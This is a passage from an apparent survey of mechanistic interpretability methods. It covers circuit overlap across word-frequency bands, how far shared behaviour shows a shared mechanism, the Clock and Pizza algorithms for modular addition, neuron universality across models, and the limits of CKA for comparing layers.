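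They divided words into four bands by their frequency in the training data, and added a control condition that sampled words according to that frequency. They ran ACDC, which removes edges one at a time, on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They did three runs for each model and condition, each with newly sampled words, and obtained 75 circuits.

The circuits at first seem specialised. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words had more edges than those for common words, and circuits from the same frequency band overlapped more than those from different bands. Overlap in the table is the number of edges two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

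| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Benefit that transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

The last column comes from a functional test. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with a core of edges that appeared in all five conditions, then added the edges found in only one condition. In the largest model, these extra edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the band they came from and by 73.3 points on the other bands, so 97% of the benefit transferred. Edges that specialised in rare words should have helped much less with common ones.

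The strict core alone kept 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. In the four larger models, adding edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap. So more than one set of edges can complete the same core, which also explains why repeated runs differed so much. In the largest model, only 21–27% of edges recurred in all three runs for a band, yet circuits from different runs worked about equally well on each other's test data.

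Interchange interventions, which did not rely on the circuits, led to the same conclusion. When the researchers replaced a model's activations at the last position with those from another sentence, the four larger models predicted the other sentence's target at least 94% of the time. The results were almost the same whether or not the two sentences came from the same band.

The usual circuit test is looser because it also keeps the selected components' other outgoing edges, and it would have hidden much of this. In the largest model, the strict core got about 12% of answers right with only its own edges, but about 97% under the looser test. A researcher using the looser test would think the core was nearly complete and have no reason to ask what else could complete it.

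A negative result like this is only informative if the method can detect real specialisation. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on the first token, either copying a word from the prompt or ignoring the prompt and recalling a memorised answer. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall on MLP layers. The overlap between circuits was 0.789 for the same rule and 0.211 for different rules. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are this different.

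The evidence against smaller differences is weaker. Edges from a band helped that band slightly more than the others, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points, a statistically significant difference in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the replacement activations that ACDC uses, because it disappeared when they set activations to zero instead. But with activations set to zero, the three largest models could barely do the task even with the extra edges, so there was hardly any benefit to compare. With average activations as replacements, only 66% of the benefit transferred in the largest model, though the difference was not significant.

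A smaller study of subject-verb agreement also found that differently structured circuits transfer well, keeping 94–99% of the benefit. Its circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, so that pattern seems specific to the copying task. Both studies used a single family of models and varied only word frequency. They also treated each edge as a unit, so they could miss specialisation in particular features or at particular positions in the text.

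Even with these limits, the study shows that two circuits can have very different edges without any detectable difference in what they compute, but it doesn't establish why. The model may contain several independent pathways that can each do the task, or ACDC may select different parts of a single redundant pathway. Bayat Makou and colleagues say their results fit both explanations, and suggest that ablating several circuits together could help distinguish them. Either way, researchers should test each circuit in the other's conditions before claiming that the two are different mechanisms.

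### Choosing among the rivals, or not

One response is to accept several explanations as long as each is useful. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation can help someone predict or control a network's behaviour without being the only one that does. This may be all that an engineer needs. But explanations that fit every test so far may predict different results on the next one. We can assign $A\vee B$ to either neuron when predicting the XOR network's answers, but we should find out which neuron matters before deleting one.

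Researchers could also adopt stricter criteria. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for all of a network's internal states, give a causal reason for leaving out any component, and pass several different kinds of test. Their data show that stricter tests can help. In the second XOR network, half of the 24 interpretations of one circuit assigned NOR to the second neuron of the first hidden layer, but none of the 12 placements that passed the interchange test did. Still, Méloux and colleagues doubt that any set of criteria will always leave only one explanation. In physics, for example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different entities but make the same predictions.

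A third option is to describe what all the acceptable explanations have in common. All 12 placements in the XOR network use the second neuron to separate the case where both inputs are yes from the others. This option resembles the razor of silence, because a researcher can report the second neuron's role with some confidence and leave open which neuron supplies $A\vee B$.

Researchers can't list every acceptable explanation of a larger model, but they can sample them. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend extracting a circuit at least three times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs, which raised accuracy by about five percentage points in their experiments. The shared edges may still reflect the biases of one search method. When they ran EAP-IG, which ranks edges by their gradients, under the same conditions, its circuits had an overlap of only 0.28 to 0.60 with those from ACDC,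 another extraction method.

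## From the same behaviour to the same mechanism

Newton's second rule assigns similar causes to similar effects. Applied to networks, animals and people, it lets us infer that two systems that behave alike probably work alike. The strength of this inference depends mostly on how easily a system with a different mechanism could have behaved the same way.

Bayes' rule makes this precise. Let $s$ be the probability, before any tests, that two systems share a mechanism, and let $q$ be the probability that two systems with different mechanisms would pass the same tests. If systems with the same mechanism always pass the same tests, then after a match

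$$P(\text{same mechanism}\mid\text{match})=\frac{s}{s+(1-s)\,q}$$

When $s$ is one half, a $q$ of 0.02 gives a probability of 98%, but a $q$ of 0.8 gives only 56%. In the second case, the match is very weak evidence, even if the behaviour is impressive.

Adding tests lowers $q$ if the tests are varied. Suppose a different mechanism has an 80% chance of passing each of ten unrelated tests. Its chance of passing all ten is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, so a match on all ten raises the probability that the mechanisms are the same from 50% to about 90%. Ten near-copies of one test would leave $q$ close to 0.8.

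Shared errors can lower $q$ much more than shared successes, because all mechanisms that do a task well give the right answers, but there are many ways to be wrong. If two students miss the same five questions on an exam with four options per question, and each chooses wrong answers at random, the chance that all five wrong answers match is 1 in 243. But if nearly everyone who misses a question picks the same tempting option, matching errors show very little.

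A shared origin also strengthens the inference, although in this formula it does so mainly by raising $s$. Raising $s$ from 0.5 to 0.9 has the same effect as dividing $q$ by nine.

### Morgan's canon and kinship

Comparative psychologists have argued for over a century about whether an animal is reasoning when it does something that people do by reasoning. In 1894, C. Lloyd Morgan answered that we should never explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough, a rule now called Morgan's canon. Morgan's dog could open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. Someone who saw only the finished trick might think the dog understood how the latch worked, but it had first lifted the latch by accident and learned from the result.

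The canon looks like an application of Newton's first rule, but counting causes differently can favour the opposite conclusion. In *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, Sober (2000) considers a behaviour shared by humans and a related species. Humans produce it by some mental process M, and the other species might use M or an alternative, A. If both use M, it may have evolved just once, in a common ancestor. If the other species uses A, two mechanisms must have evolved. Counting evolutionary changes therefore favours M in both species, even when M is the higher process.

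Halina (2026) points out in *Morgan's Canon* that the hypothesis with the fewest evolutionary changes may involve more cognitive processes than its rivals. Morgan seems to have recognised that these two kinds of simplicity can conflict. He warned that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth", and thought the simplest hypothesis about animals was that they are just like us.

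According to *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon* (Clatterbuck and Sober, 2025), Morgan's argument for the canon had two premises. The first is that an organism with a higher faculty must also have a lower one, and the second is that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If both are true, a higher faculty that only duplicated what the lower one did would not have evolved. Morgan's argument therefore depends on claims about evolution, which may be false for a given species, rather than on a general preference for simplicity.

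The argument from kinship also works only if the two species inherited the behaviour from a common ancestor. Some ants make slaves, as people have, but the behaviours evolved separately, so giving them the same psychological cause doesn't reduce the number of evolutionary changes we have to assume. As in the earlier example of birds' wings, counting changes is a good guide only if descendants' traits depend on their ancestors' traits and lineages evolve independently after they split. Under these conditions, finding M in one species makes M more probable in the other, and the evidence is usually stronger when the species are more closely related.

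Halina suggests a more modest use for the canon. Nearly all vertebrates can learn by association, so a researcher who finds a clever behaviour in one of them has a specific reason to rule out associative learning first. Similar advice applies to neural networks, which are known to pick up superficial patterns in their training data. A researcher should rule out such patterns as the explanation for a high score before concluding that a network solves a problem the way people do.

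### What networks have instead of ancestors

Sober doubted that the argument from kinship extends to computers. People and computers have no common ancestors. We built computers to produce certain behaviours, but that is arguably no reason to think they produce them as we do. Ancestry is only one kind of common cause, however. Students of the same teacher resemble each other, and if I have the flu, my neighbours are more likely to have it.

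Two networks can share several such causes. Models fine-tuned from the same base model start with copies of the same weights, which is close to literal inheritance. Networks that start from different random weights may share only their training data, architecture and training procedure. Whittington and Dorrell (2026) argue in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* that such shared conditions can leave few workable algorithms.

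One of their examples shows that the mechanism a network learns can depend on the data. A small network has to sort four three-dimensional points into two classes. In two of the dimensions, the points form an XOR problem, which no straight line can solve. In the third, the classes are a distance $\Delta$ apart. When $\Delta$ is large, the network uses two neurons to read the class from the third dimension, but when $\Delta$ is small, it uses four neurons, one for each point. Networks of both kinds can classify all four points correctly, so someone who saw only their answers could not tell that they work differently.

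Architecture can matter as much. On some tasks that require remembering a sequence, standard recurrent networks keep each item in its own slot, as the prefrontal cortex seems to, while recurrent networks with an external memory learn a mechanism more like the brain's system for tracking position. Training matters too, because penalties on large weights or high activity rule out solutions that would otherwise be just as good.

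These constraints may explain why networks sometimes converge on biological mechanisms. Networks trained to keep track of their position by adding up their movements have learned the kind of circuit that biologists found in flies and mammals. But Whittington and Dorrell say their general thesis is "a long way from substantiated", and their best examples come from tasks with simple, well-understood algorithms. For vision and language, researchers often can't say what algorithm the network or the brain uses.

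Some critics think behaviour is no evidence of a cognitive ability in an AI system unless there is a theoretical reason to expect the ability, such as a connection between the system's words and things in the world. *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias* (Bruce Rushing, 2024) argues that this rule has an absurd consequence. Suppose half of all systems have the required feature, and only half of those systems have the ability. The probability that a system has the ability is then 25%. Suppose also that, among systems with the feature, passing a test raises this probability to 80%. Under the critics' rule, passing must leave the overall probability at 25% when we don't know whether a system has the feature. This is possible only if 31% of the systems that pass have the feature, compared with 50% of all systems. Passing the test would then be evidence against the feature, and failing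 would be evidence for it.

A better response to the critics' worry is to accept that $q$ may be high. A match with a $q$ of 0.8 still provides weak evidence.

### Different parts, same output

Philosophers object more generally to inferring similar mechanisms from similar behaviour, because many physical arrangements can perform the same function. A pendulum and a quartz crystal can both keep time. Functionalists in the philosophy of mind likewise hold that one mental state can have different physical bases in different creatures, which they call multiple realisation.

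The strength of the objection depends on whether the claim is about parts or algorithms. For claims about parts, $q$ is often close to 1, so shared behaviour is almost no evidence, but $q$ may be much lower for claims about algorithms.

Even if the parts differ, the algorithms may be the same. Sober imagines discovering that two related species produce the same behaviour with different neural states. The second state might realise the same mental process, M, in another way, or it might realise a different one, A. Evolution had to change the neural state twice in either case, so the species' kinship is no longer a reason to favour M.

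Biologists call it degeneracy when structurally different systems do the same thing. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Lukas Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) cites detailed models of neurons that differ considerably in make-up but behave almost identically. Other researchers have found the same in models of whole neural circuits. These models show that degeneracy is possible, and recordings from living brains suggest that it occurs. In several species and brain regions, the neural activity that accompanies a stimulus drifts over time, even while perception and behaviour seem stable. Degeneracy may even be useful. Whittington and Dorrell mention that redundant ion channels help keep a neuron's electrical properties steady when the temperature changes.

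### One function, many hidden layers

In a very simple kind of network, one can calculate exactly how far behaviour constrains internal activity. A two-layer linear network multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W_1$ to get its hidden activity, then multiplies that by $W_2$ to get its output. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

$$W_2W_1x=(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)x$$

because $Q^{-1}$ undoes whatever $Q$ did. Replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ changes the hidden activity but leaves the output the same for every possible input.

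Suppose the network just copies two numbers, so $W_1$ and $W_2$ are both the identity matrix, and let

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-3\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

| Input | Hidden activity before | Hidden activity after | Output in both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (3, 1) | (0, 1) |

The two networks compute the same function, but the hidden activities for the two inputs are perpendicular in the first network and point in nearly the same direction in the second, with a cosine of 0.95. A researcher who compared the hidden layers might conclude that only the second network treats the inputs as similar.

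Lukas Braun and colleagues asked which further requirements would restore the link between function and hidden activity. Requiring good performance on new data doesn't restore it, because the two networks in the example agree on all data. Requiring robustness to input noise doesn't either, because the error this noise adds depends only on the product $W_2W_1$, which $Q$ leaves unchanged.

Requiring small weights does restore it. The squared weights add up to 4 in the first network, the lowest possible total for a network that copies its input, and to 22 in the second. The only matrices $Q$ that keep the total at 4 are rotations and reflections, which preserve all the angles between hidden activities. Requiring robustness to noise in the weights has the same effect here, because the damage from that noise grows with the same total. But in general the two requirements can lead to different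 patterns of similarity, so researchers need to know which one shaped each network before comparing their hidden layers.

Non-linear networks can also behave the same way with different hidden activity. Lukas Braun and colleagues took a network with 1,024 hidden neurons that classified handwritten digits and reshaped its hidden activity into a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted label of any training image. They also changed networks in ways that exactly preserve the output, such as adding neurons with no outgoing connections. Noise in the weights usually harmed the changed networks more than the originals.

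The analysis deliberately ignores how a network might reach each solution, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce elephants. Training often favours small weights, so similar functions may go with similar hidden activity more often than the algebra requires. But any such tendency would come from training, so a researcher can't infer it from the matching outputs alone.

### Clocks and pizzas

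The two linear networks represent their inputs differently, but they hardly count as having different algorithms. Networks trained on modular addition do seem to learn different algorithms. Modular addition is addition on a clock face, so 10 + 3 is 1 on a 12-hour clock. For a clock with $p$ hours, the network receives two numbers $a$ and $b$ from 0 to $p-1$ and has to give the remainder of $a+b$ after division by $p$.

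Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how small transformers do this. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) calls their solution the trigonometric algorithm. It has three steps:

1. Turn each number into a point on a circle, so that $a$ becomes $(\cos wa,\ \sin wa)$ with $w=2\pi k/p$ for some whole number $k$, and do the same for $b$.
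2. Add the angles by multiplying coordinates:

$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb$$

$$\sin w(a+b)=\sin wa\cos wb+\cos wa\sin wb$$

3. Give each possible answer $c$ the logit

$$\cos w(a+b)\cos wc+\sin w(a+b)\sin wc=\cos w(a+b-c)$$

The last expression is highest when $c$ is the correct sum. Going all the way round the circle returns to the same point, so the expression accounts for the remainder. One circle separates the best answers only slightly. With 113 numbers, the correct answer gets 1 and the next best gets 0.998. Those two answers are usually further apart on a circle with a different $k$, so a network uses several values of $k$ at once and adds the logits.

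Nanda and colleagues confirmed the algorithm by examining weights and activations and by ablating particular frequencies. They were studying grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later suddenly starts to get new ones right. The trigonometric mechanism had grown gradually, and *A Toy Model of Universality* notes in summarising the work that the components responsible appear before the sudden improvement. So a network can behave much the same at two points in training even though its internal mechanism has changed considerably between them.

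It would have been natural to assume that other networks with perfect scores on this task use the same algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that some don't. They call the trigonometric algorithm the Clock and describe a second one, the Pizza. It also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between the points for $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

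All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find the line nearest the midpoint. The regions around these lines look like slices of a pizza. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 and 6 + 7 both equal 1. Their midpoints lie on the same line but on opposite sides of the centre. The first is 0.26 of the circle's radius from the centre, and the second is 0.97.

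Because opposite slices belong to the same answer, the network needs something like an absolute value, which ordinary neurons can easily provide. The Clock needs multiplication, for which a transformer can use attention. In practice, Pizza networks use the approximation $|\cos t|-|\sin t|\approx\cos 2t$ to turn half the sum into the whole sum, and the logit for $c$ is roughly

$$\Big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos w(a+b-c)$$

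The first factor, which doesn't appear in the Clock's logit, makes the Pizza less confident about numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle. The Pizza fails completely when the numbers are exactly opposite. For example, the midpoints for 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 are both at the centre, although the answers are 8 and 10.

Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the algorithms apart. They compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention was fixed, so it could not use attention to multiply. They trained both with $p=59$.

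| Test | Fixed attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in the correct logit that $a-b$ doesn't explain (0 to 1) | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Similarity of the effects of changing $a$'s and $b$'s embeddings | 99% | 33% |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

The first row is what we would expect if only the fixed-attention network used the Pizza. The second row fits too, because a midpoint treats the two embeddings alike, whereas in a product the effect of changing one depends on the other. When Zhong and colleagues kept just one circle of the fixed-attention network, its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of $a-b$. The Pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variation in its logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. With three further circles, which work best on the pairs that the main ones handle worst, the network was correct on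 every pair again.

Zhong and colleagues also trained many networks with attention partly fixed. As the amount of normal attention increased, the learned algorithm changed fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks needed more attention to learn the Clock. Similar architecture is therefore some reason to expect a shared algorithm, as kinship would be, since two networks of the same width with the same amount of attention will often share one. But only 34% of the one-layer transformers with perfect scores had clearly circular embeddings, and in deeper networks the share was between 6% and 12%. Zhong and colleagues did not work out which algorithms the others use.

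So $q$ is close to 1 for a perfect score on this task. The researchers could tell the algorithms apart by comparing the logits as well as the answers, which is a finer test of behaviour, and by intervening on the embeddings.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the difference between Clock and Pizza networks is smaller than it looks, because both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that a number from 0 to 14 is fixed by its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. If the remainders are 2 and 3, the number must be 8. Each group of neurons similarly narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and the groups together single out one. In one group in a Pizza network with $p=59$, a neuron that responds strongly to a number also responds to the numbers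 4 above and 4 below it. After a suitable relabelling of the inputs, the Pizza neurons look almost identical to simpler ones.

These accounts are compatible because they describe the networks at different levels. The shared description explains why both kinds of network combine several frequencies, but predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong still requires knowing whether it is a Clock or a Pizza. Moving to a more abstract description whenever two mechanisms differ is also risky, because a sufficiently abstract description would fit any network that gives the right answers.

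Sometimes an apparent difference in mechanism comes from the method of analysis. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a network trained on modular multiplication converts it into addition by using logarithms. For example, modulo 7, the powers of 3 from $3^0$ to $3^5$ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Multiplying 2 by 6 then amounts to adding their exponents, 2 and 3, which gives $3^5$, or 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. Such networks had seemed to need a different and less interpretable algorithm than networks trained on addition, because they appeared to use every frequency. The paper attributes this to the use of a Fourier transform suited to addition. With the version suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies remain.

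### Shared errors in people and language models

Researchers also infer a shared mechanism from shared behaviour when they compare people with language models. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, argue from shared errors that both reason about everyday situations largely by matching patterns. They gave 142 people and 46 models short problems with two possible answers. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the respondent must say whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The intended answer is "colder", but both people and models tended to answer "warmer".

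People were right 71% of the time, but their accuracy varied with details that shouldn't matter. When the object on the table was coffee, 79% correctly said it would get colder, but when it was stew, fewer than 1% did. People given the same problem again tended to repeat their errors, which suggests the errors were not just lapses of attention. Across types of problem, human accuracy correlated at 0.89 with the performance of Gemma-4-12B, the model that fitted people best. On problems that varied only the object, the correlation was 0.40.

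To find the cause inside the models, Studdiford and Lupyan then patched attention heads with activations from altered problems. Some alterations changed the relation that determines the answer, for example from "north" to "south", and others changed an irrelevant detail, for example from a painting to a mountain. This gave each head one score for sensitivity to abstract structure and another for sensitivity to content. Setting the most content-sensitive heads to zero reduced the models' match with human accuracy much more than removing random heads did. Removing the most structure-sensitive heads reduced it less than removing random ones. The pattern held across the 15 models they tested this way.

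This is reasonable evidence that content-sensitive heads help produce the human-like errors in these models, but part of the lost resemblance to people may come from general damage. Removing these heads also made the models worse at the task. The heads tend to be in earlier layers, where an ablation disturbs more of the later computation, and the random heads were not matched by layer.

The inference from the models to people is weaker. Shared errors are strong evidence of a shared mechanism only if a different mechanism would be unlikely to produce them. But language models learn from text that people wrote. If people expect stew to get warmer when someone turns on a stove, their writing probably reflects that expectation, and a model could learn it from the text whatever process produced it in people. The text is a common cause of the kind Sober describes, but it mainly transmits the products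 of human thought and contains much less information about how people produce them. A model with a different mechanism could therefore easily make the same errors, so the match is weak evidence.

The human errors also have other explanations. People might have an abstract model of the situation but make mistakes in applying it because their time and memory are limited. They might also assume that a story about soup and a stove wouldn't mention the stove unless the soup was on it, and so answer a slightly different question. A language model could learn the same assumption.

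Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge some of this. They can't intervene on people's mental representations as they do on a model's, and they don't deny that people and models also have abstract representations. People can step back and see that they have made a mistake. More accurate models, such as DeepSeek-R1 (90%) and GPT-5.2 (87%), also resembled people less, so the resemblance is not a general feature of language models that can do the task.

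The human results alone are good evidence against the hypothesis that people apply an abstract, content-independent model without error. To support the claim of a shared mechanism, researchers could use the heads in a language model to predict human errors on problems unlike any in its training text, or to predict how people's errors change under time pressure. Such predictions would lower $q$, because a language model that had only learned people's answers would be less likely to get them right.

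## From similar components to similar functions

Researchers also apply Newton's second rule to the parts of networks. When they find a head in a new model that resembles a known head, they give it the same name and attribute the same function to it. When this inference is right, it saves them from repeating Wang and colleagues' experiments for every head in every model. But "resembles" can mean that two components respond to the same inputs, have the same effect on the output, or sit in the same place in their networks. Components that are alike in one of these ways can differ in another.

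### Three grounds of resemblance

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, describe neurons for which the first two grounds conflict. In the last layers of GPT-2 medium, "suppression neurons" lower the logits of a group of related tokens, such as years, but they are active far more often when the next token belongs to that group. Someone who looked only at what activates such a neuron would expect it to help the model predict years, as many "prediction neurons" do. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that suppression neurons activate when a year is plausible but not certain, and that the two kinds of neuron together make the model's estimate better calibrated.

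A component's direct effect on the logits can also be misleading. One neuron in the final layer has unusually large weights but hardly favours any token over another, so it seems to do nothing. When the researchers held its activation at higher values, the residual stream grew, and normalisation then shrank all the logits together. The ranking of the tokens stayed mostly the same, but the model became less confident.

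A component's position in the network is a weaker clue to its function. Gurnee and colleagues found that prediction neurons become more common after the middle of GPT-2 medium and that suppression neurons take over near the end. They saw this in five copies of the model trained from different random weights, and saw much the same in five Pythia models. However, *Beyond Patching* (2026) finds that tasks fall into nearly the same families in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, but the components that serve all the tasks sit in early layers in GPT-2 small and in middle to late layers in Pythia-160M. Part of this difference may come from noisier measurements in Pythia-160M.

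### The universality hypothesis

Naming a new component after a similar one in another network makes most sense if different networks tend to learn the same components. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, which holds that similar features and circuits form in different networks. If it is largely true, Gurnee and colleagues write, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of circuits to consult when studying a new model. Detailed manual work on one network is much less valuable if every network has its own circuits.

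Induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, are the best-known evidence. Catherine Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that these heads form in models of many sizes after about 2 to 5 billion tokens of training. The change looks sudden but may have several gradual causes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers held parts of the computation fixed during training and traced the change to three sub-circuits that develop continuously. They found no single head that the whole change depended on.

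Successor heads turn an item in an ordered sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, searched for them using the models' weights:

1. Take a token from one of eight kinds of sequence, such as days, months, letters or numbers.
2. Compute what a head would add to each logit if it attended only to that token.
3. Count a success if the next item gets more than any other item in the same sequence.
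4. Call the head a successor head if it succeeds on more than half of all the tokens.

They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. The test is lenient in that it compares "Tuesday" only with other days.

The heads also seem to work on a shared representation of order. In Pythia-1.4B, Gould and colleagues found features shared by numbers with the same last digit, such as 2, 32 and 172. They trained a probe to read the last digit from numerals, and it also gave the right position for 94 of 102 items in the other sequences, such as second for February. This makes it less likely that the head has memorised eight separate lists.

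### The same algorithm with different heads

The same component can also function differently at different points in training. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tracked circuits over 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens, then abruptly stopped acting as one at 30 billion. The model's main successor head, in layer 5, lost its successor behaviour towards the end of training, as a head in layer 11 began to show it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed stable through these changes.

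Tigges and colleagues measured each step of the indirect-object circuit separately to check whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads. For instance, they disturbed the S-Inhibition Heads' influence on the Name Mover Heads, then divided the effect by that of disturbing every earlier head that could influence the Name Mover Heads. A ratio near 100% means the step depends almost entirely on the S-Inhibition Heads. In models with at least 160 million parameters, most ratios stayed above 50% from the time the circuit formed, and none changed sharply when heads swapped roles. The algorithm was not the same in every model, since the Pythia-160M circuit has no Duplicate Token Heads.

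So the algorithm persisted even as the attention heads implementing it changed. But all these models belong to one family and were trained on the same data, and the tasks were simple enough for small models to do. Tigges and colleagues think that models may use less similar algorithms on harder tasks, which can be solved in more ways.

### Matching neurons by correlation

Gurnee and colleagues tested universality in individual neurons under favourable conditions. Their five copies of each GPT-2 model shared the same architecture and data but had different random seeds, which set the starting weights. If neurons don't recur across seeds, they are unlikely to recur across bigger changes.

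They recorded activations on 100 million tokens and looked, for each neuron $i$ in one model, for the most strongly correlated neuron $j$ in each other model $m$. They then subtracted a baseline:

$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\Big(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m}-\max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}\Big)$$

Here $M$ is the set of other models, $\rho$ is the correlation between two neurons, and $\bar\rho$ is the correlation after a random matrix has mixed the neurons in each layer of the other model $m$. The baseline is high if $m$ has the same information but not in a single neuron. A best match of 0.8 with a baseline of 0.2 gives 0.6, which is above the 0.5 threshold the researchers used for calling a neuron universal. They say no principle determines that threshold.

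Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium passed, as did 1.26% of neurons in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. The neurons that passed were usually easy to interpret. Many respond to one word, and 18 of the 26 letters have a neuron that responds to the letter and to tokens beginning with it. A recurring neuron is therefore a good candidate for study, but a researcher who picks an arbitrary neuron is unlikely to find its counterpart in another model.

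In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) found that the share of neurons that were universal across five copies of GPT-2 small rose from 4.74% a quarter of the way through training to 5.71% at three quarters. More than 80% of universal neurons remained universal at later checkpoints. Setting all the universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, while setting all the others to zero changed them very little.

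The last result would make the universal neurons extremely important, since the others make up about 94% of the total. It is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 small could no longer do the indirect-object task without its later MLP layers. The two studies used different copies of the model and measured different things, but someone should replicate the result before others rely on it. Even if it holds, it shows that universal neurons matter, not whether matched neurons do the same job.

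### Comparing whole layers

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares two layers without pairing their neurons. Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed it for neural networks in 2019. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations of two layers on the same inputs, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, after subtracting each column's average. The linear version is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

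where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result is the same as if one listed how similar each network makes every pair of inputs, and then compared the two lists. It is 1 when the lists agree up to scale and 0 when no neuron in one layer correlates with any in the other.

Suppose the input consists of two signals, $u$ and $v$, each equal to 1 or −1, which gives four possible inputs. Four networks have two neurons each:

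| Network | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| A | $u$ | $v$ |
| B | $(u+v)/\sqrt2$ | $(u-v)/\sqrt2$ |
| C | $10u$ | $v$ |
| D | $10u$ | $uv$ |

The next table gives the CKA for three pairs of networks and the best correlation between each neuron in the first network and any neuron in the second.

| Pair | CKA | Best correlations |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.71 and 0.71 |
| A and C | 0.71 | 1 and 1 |
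| C and D | 0.9999 | 1 and 0 |

Networks A and B have a perfect CKA score because B is A with its axes rotated, and CKA ignores rotations. A perfect score therefore doesn't mean that any neuron has a counterpart. The neurons of A and C match exactly under correlation, which ignores differences in scale, but their CKA is lower because C gives much more weight to $u$. A later layer might be sensitive to those differences in scale.

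The comparison of C and D is the most worrying because they get a nearly perfect score even though their second neurons are unrelated. One holds $v$, and the other records whether the signals match. This difference barely affects CKA because the first neuron varies so much more. If the output depended only on the second neuron, the two networks would behave differently despite their score. Networks can also compute the same function with different hidden activity, as the linear networks in the previous section did.

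Width causes another problem. For two sets of independent random activations, with $n$ inputs and $p$ neurons in each, CKA averages roughly

$$\frac{p}{n+p}$$

With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated layers would score about 0.43 if each had 768 neurons and about 0.80 if each had 4,096. Larger networks can therefore seem more alike for purely statistical reasons. Using many more inputs than neurons reduces this bias, and so do corrected versions of the formula.

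### Sparse features and rotated directions

Rotations may explain part of the disagreement about universality. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) studies a small two-layer transformer and Pythia-70M, and reports that copies of the same model trained from different seeds learn the same features but represent them in different directions. The features match after a researcher rotates one copy's activations to fit the other's. This is plausible for the residual stream, where no axis is special. The axes do matter for neurons, because each neuron applies its non-linear function separately. If the paper is right, researchers can transfer a probe from one copy to another after finding the rotation, but comparing individual weights will make the copies look unrelated.

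Features found by sparse autoencoders also have to be matched across models. Researchers train a separate dictionary for each model, and *What, Where, and How* (2026) points out that two such dictionaries have no built-in correspondence, so feature 500 in one need not match feature 500 in the other. Michael Lan and colleagues (2025) therefore paired features whose activations correlate, then compared how the paired features are arranged in each model. Nandan and colleagues summarise the result as significant alignment across models. Pairing features this way risks the error that suppression neurons illustrate, since two features can be active on the same text but affect the output differently.

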